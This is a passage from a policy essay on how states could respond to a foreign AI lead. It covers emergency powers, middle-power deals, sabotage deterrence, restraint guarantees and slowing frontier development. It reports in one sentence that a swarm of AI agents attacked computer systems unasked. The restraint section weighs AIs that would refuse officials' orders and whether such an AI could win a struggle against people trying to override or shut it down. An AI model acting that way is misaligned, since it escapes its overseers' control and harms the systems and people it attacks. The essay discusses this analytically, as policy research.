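The assumed pace hardly affects the gap after two months, but over 30 months it determines whether the gap roughly doubles or grows 181-fold. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so applying METR's range to two countries assumes that the follower gets no speed-up from AI. That is unlikely while the follower's researchers can use open models, so the true difference in pace is probably smaller than the acceleration at the leading company.

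The largest figures are the least believable because they require both rates to hold for years. A leader three times as fast as the follower would double its capability eighteen times in 48 months, increasing it more than 260,000-fold. This assumes no shortage of chips or electricity and no successful theft. If the follower copied every advance six months later, its rate would soon match the leader's and the ratio between their capabilities would stop growing.

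If the rates are equal, even a four-year delay leaves the ratio unchanged. But a government can safely delay only if it knows the rates are equal, and published benchmarks may not show this. If a twofold difference in rates went unnoticed for thirteen months before the 30-month response began, the ratio would grow about 41-fold in total instead of 13-fold.

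## Proposals to shorten the delay or slow the shift

A government that expects to respond too late to an AI lead can try to decide sooner, start building earlier, or get the leader to slow down. The table sorts five proposals by what they would change.

| Proposal | Effect on timing | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Standby powers, reserved funds and agreed triggers | Shortens the decision lag | Legislatures, before a crisis |
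| Leverage by middle powers | Gives access to frontier AI without the full build time, or an earlier start on building it | Several middle powers together |
| Threats to sabotage a rival's project | Delays the leader | Mainly the United States and China |
| Restraint by the leader | Saves no time, but makes a late response less dangerous | The leading state |
| Slower development | Gives more time for every stage | AI companies and the governments of leading states |

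### Deciding before the crisis

A legislature can decide part of its response in advance. It can give ministers powers to use only in an emergency, or set aside money for a particular kind of crisis. It can also define a trigger, an event that releases the powers or the money without another vote. For example, a parliament might let ministers buy computing power and shorten planning procedures for data centres once two independent testers agreed that a foreign AI system had passed a set level of ability. Officials would still have to notice the system, but they would not then have to negotiate a law.

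The British act of 1940 passed in an afternoon partly because it extended a law from the year before. A reserve fund saves more time if officials already know what they would buy. In Germany, for example, weapons orders did not rise much until about a year after the government created its €100 billion fund. A reserve for AI would need sites with permits and power connections, and draft contracts with suppliers.

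*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work when one of their models fails. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. A government could tie a reserve fund to similar tests, but only if testers could examine the strongest models in time. Tests limited to public models would have missed much of the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic.

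Scholars disagree about how much freedom to give the executive in an emergency. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that people can act both fast and well in a crisis if they have deliberated and practised beforehand, and she disputes the idea that a crisis leaves no time to think. Her examples include resuscitation training, mutual-aid agreements between communities in Saskatchewan, and Switzerland's nuclear shelters for its whole population. She also wants Congress to keep its power to decide on war, where a slow procedure can be an advantage.

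William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), worries that faster economic and social change moves power from legislatures to executives, because statutes go out of date sooner and lawmakers delegate more. He wants legislatures to adapt to keep up. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argue that legislators and judges should usually defer to the executive in an emergency, since it has better information and can act quickly and in secret. On that view, a law with fixed triggers might hold back a government in an emergency nobody foresaw.

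History partly supports Posner and Vermeule. The US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 three days after its release. But Truman himself was the main obstacle to rearmament in the spring of 1950, and Boris Johnson's government lost weeks in early 2020 despite its large majority in Parliament. Legislatures passed emergency laws within days in 1940 and 2020, so bypassing them would have saved little time. Bypassing them would save months in an ordinary budget, where reserved funds would help most.

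Standby powers can also outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergency powers usually become permanent. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by setting expiry dates. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep it.

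Short expiry dates on special powers would hinder a build-up, because firms need years of orders before they will expand. A legislature could let the powers lapse quickly but still honour the contracts ministers signed under them. It would also have to define when an AI emergency ends, which is harder than for a war or an epidemic if the technology keeps improving.

### Using AI to decide faster

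Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI could help officials sort intelligence reports, draft bills and compare suppliers' offers, which would shorten the decision lag.

Evidence from early trials is mixed. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant from Microsoft, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same product and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Adoption grew quickly in the United States, where the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at selected federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

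Twenty-six minutes is about 6 percent of a working day. Cutting the American budget cycle of at least 28 months by 6 percent would bring the money forward by about seven weeks. Today's models are much better than those of 2024 and could save officials more time, but the largest delays in that cycle came from disagreement. If a decision takes three months of paperwork and nine months of bargaining, an AI system that did all the paperwork instantly would still leave a nine-month delay. The system might suggest a new compromise, but party leaders would still have to accept it.

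Ministers may also approve analysis they have no time to check. A middle power that relied on an American model could lose access to it during the crisis it was trying to manage. It could fall back on an open model, but the leading state's officials would probably have a better one.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

American AI developers depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips, South Korea makes high-speed memory, and Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described two ways to use such assets.

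#### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht prefers what he calls "compute-for-access", in which a country hosts a large data centre for an American developer and the developer guarantees local customers the same models as American ones. The country gets frontier AI without training a model itself. A big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so he thinks a host would need to offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.

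He would make these deals with companies rather than the US government, which might reopen an agreement over an unrelated issue. After Britain and the United States signed a technology pact, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A developer with expensive data centres in an allied country would also have its own reason to lobby Washington not to cut that country off.

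But a promise of equal access would not have restored Fable 5 in June 2026, when American customers lost the model too. Leicht also separates ordinary commercial access from access to restricted models such as Mythos. To use the restricted models, a country would need to meet security standards that the United States would probably set, including limits on its companies' ties to China.

#### A joint frontier model

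The more ambitious plan is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht roughly estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years and require about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Ideally, he would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They would pay into a company that worked like an American AI laboratory, and each would appoint one person to deal with it, to keep ministers from interfering in the engineering.

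The price would rise while governments negotiated. Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, as chips became scarcer and American developers moved further ahead. If the price kept rising by 20 percent every six months, sixteen months of negotiation would increase it to about

$500 billion × 1.2^(16/6) ≈ $810 billion

Germany's weapons orders did not rise substantially until sixteen months after the invasion of Ukraine. Leicht fears that treasuries would approve each new price only after it was out of date. The EU adopted its SAFE defence loans in about ten weeks, which suggests that European governments can raise money faster. But SAFE lends to governments for purchases they choose themselves, while a joint model would require them to give up control of the money.

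The United States could also persuade members to leave one at a time. Suppose five governments each pledge $100 billion, and Washington offers one of them guaranteed access to American models if it leaves. The other four must then pay $125 billion each. If a second leaves, the remaining three must pay about $167 billion each, which makes the next American offer more attractive. Leicht expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to stay out at first because they still value their separate relationships with Washington. That would leave Canada, as much of Europe as would join, and perhaps Australia and New Zealand.

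His remedy is to collect all the money on the first day and never refund it. A member that left would save nothing, and the others would not have to replace its share. But the rule would make finance ministers more reluctant to join, especially since they would be paying for a project with no clear business case.

Members would also have to withstand American retaliation. Washington could impose tariffs, reduce intelligence cooperation, or stop selling chips and the AI coding tools that engineers would need to start the project. The coalition could respond by limiting supplies of chipmaking equipment. Leicht thinks both sides would do better if equipment kept flowing to the United States and some finished chips came back. He also suspects Washington would not take the project seriously enough to block it early.

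A cheaper option would be an open model that stayed about four months behind the leaders. Leicht doubts it would solve the problem. The United States would dislike losing its exclusive advantage after four months, and a follower that depended on copying would need continued access to American models. If capability doubled every four months, such a follower would always have half the leader's capability. That might be enough for ordinary business, but not for a state worried that the leader would use each four-month head start to make gains in research and industry.

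Leicht does not expect the joint project to happen, but he would support it if the United States blocked deals on data centres and enough governments were willing to pay. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI because catching up looks too hard. It recommends buying shares in AI companies, hosting data centres and supporting American foreign policy in return for access. It also wants middle powers to be ready, as a last resort, to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

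That threat might be hard to believe, because Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection against China and other countries, and European governments want American help against Russia. Forethought accepts that the idea is far outside current political debate, but thinks it could become more acceptable if governments saw AI as vital to their security. The threat also loses value with time, because a leader whose AI can design chips and run factories needs its allies' equipment less.

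### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that cannot catch up could try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Great powers would not try to win a monopoly on superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or in the worst case by force. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

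Compared with building a rival AI system, sabotage would need few new factories and usually no public vote. It would also address the commitment problem, since a declining state would not have to rely on a rising rival's promises. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect and cheaper to disrupt than to build.

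The threat works only if each side can tell when the other is close to a dangerous breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres would not reveal this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. Better methods had made up for much of the difference in hardware. Progress might also come in bursts or happen in several laboratories at once.

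False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose an agency reviews a rival's projects 100 times, and a dangerous breakthrough is close in 5 of those cases. The agency recognises 4 of the 5, but also raises the alarm in 10 of the other 95, so 10 of its 14 alarms are false. A government that attacked after every alarm could start a war each time it was wrong. If it waited for better evidence, it might miss a dangerous breakthrough.

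Each side might also attack early because it feared the other was about to. Spying adds to this fear, since secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up. Deciding in secret would be quick, but it would prevent legislators and outside experts from correcting a mistaken estimate like those behind the missile gap.

To keep a stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what different kinds of attack would mean, keep large data centres away from cities, and separate threatening projects from ordinary commercial services. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. AI inspectors might eventually be able to protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

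Inspections would answer much of the objection if they worked, but AI Frontiers points out that the technology for them does not yet exist. A state might also fear that an inspection would show its rival where to strike. Even successful sabotage would only cause a delay, because the engineers could rebuild.

Most middle powers could not take part on equal terms. Forethought suggests that the United States could give its allies a way to disable American data centres, which they would use if Washington took their chips and later withdrew access to its AI. That would make an American promise of continued access easier to believe. But Washington would have to trust several foreign governments not to disable the data centres by mistake or in an unrelated dispute, and it seems unlikely to do so unless it badly needed their chips.

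### Restraint that rivals could believe

The leading state could also try to persuade other states that it would not use its AI to destroy their independence. If they believed it, they would have less reason to attack it, and a late response would be less dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it gained powerful AI well before its adversaries.

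A public promise is the easiest step, but two changes could make it worthless. The United States might gain so much power that it could break the promise with little harm to itself. Its intentions could also change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want different things once they have the power to get them. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

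States often show that they mean what they say by making a sacrifice, but an aggressive leader would have at least as much reason to make one as a peaceful leader. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any leader, and that dominating rivals later would be worth another 50 to an aggressive one. A peaceful leader would give up as much as 10 to reassure rivals, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 60. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two apart by any sacrifice that a peaceful leader is willing to make.

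A deposit that the leader would lose only if it attacked could work better. If the deposit were worth more than 50, even the aggressive leader in the example would gain nothing from domination. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements among the more promising, although governments have hardly tried them. Somebody outside the leader's reach would have to hold the deposit, and it would have to keep its value in a world that AI might make much richer. If the gains from domination were enormous, no realistic deposit would be large enough.

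The most convincing guarantee would make an attack impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty even when officials order it. Patell and Guest describe several obstacles.

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- General scientific ability could still lead to new weapons, even if the AI refused to design them directly.
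- A system that kept its promise could help to build a successor that did not.
- Rivals would need to check the known systems and also be sure that no secret ones existed.

Forethought proposes a similar guarantee for middle powers but adds that Americans could retrain the AI, switch it off or build another. A guarantee that survived all of this would require giving the AI a great deal of military and political power. Outsiders would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to override it, and they couldn't determine that by examining its software.

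Patell and Guest reply that rivals may not need complete certainty. A foreign government would probably doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get one, and that it would use one to destroy another state. If the government put each probability at one half, given the ones before it, the combined risk would be 1 in 8. Measures that halved only the last probability would reduce the combined risk to 1 in 16, which could make waiting look better than a war with a nuclear power. The reassurance would also need to last only until the other state caught up or found another defence.

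This reply is strongest while a lead is small and its consequences are uncertain, so the United States would do better to begin early. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that guide its companies' AI systems, make those rules hard to remove, and keep talking to rivals so they could notice a change in its intentions. Hardware that limited what AI systems could do might provide stronger evidence, but its designers have said it could take several years to develop, which would be too late under the shortest forecasts.

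### Slowing development

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a certain capability level gets built, within a country or internationally. By September 2026, some leaders of the top AI companies also wanted this. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

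Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing frontier AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that they then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

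The firm commitments were much narrower than the endorsements. Anthropic promised to give evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but their presence does not slow the company. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and wanted the time gained to be used to build better safeguards.

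#### Six weeks and two or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

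The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The effect is small because the delay applies to one training run while other research continues. Waiting periods have more effect because they keep the newest AI out of the research that produces its successors.

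| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
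| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the gain is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Their estimate of the delay to superintelligence, 126 days, is close to Lifland's estimates, but it comes from the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two results are not independent. If that model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, both could be badly wrong.

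The last figure in the table comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, auditors to check these disclosures, and companies to move computers from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. They expect a year to be too short to make superintelligence safe, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

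A year would still be a large gain for other governments. It is six times as long as Congress's debate on Lend-Lease, though less than half the time it took to build the *Lexington*. But a cap would also take time to adopt. To make one compulsory by January 2027, Congress would have had to pass a law within weeks of the proposal. Companies could act sooner voluntarily, although Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. Altman thought companies could begin safety work without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

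#### Would slowing down only help China?

American companies might lose their lead by slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, a one-year American slowdown could use up the whole lead.

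Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The disagreement is about how much time safety research needs and whether China would respond to an American pause by slowing down or by catching up.

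Neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily check how fast the other is developing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company was sincere. Anthropic has since accepted evaluators and delayed a training run, which is some evidence against that suspicion, but Chinese developers have not made the same commitments. The White House has agreed with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not show how fast either country was developing AI.

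Amodei expects narrow agreements to come first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

For a middle power, even a shared slowdown would help. If leader and follower both progressed at half the illustrative rates used earlier, their doubling times would be 8 and 16 months. During a 30-month response, the ratio between them would then grow less than 4-fold instead of 13-fold:

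2^(30/8 − 30/16) ≈ 3.7

Slowing AI works because parliamentary debates and construction take the same number of months however fast AI advances. A government that also cut its response time to 21 months would limit the growth to about 2.5-fold. But the pace of AI depends mostly on decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few companies.
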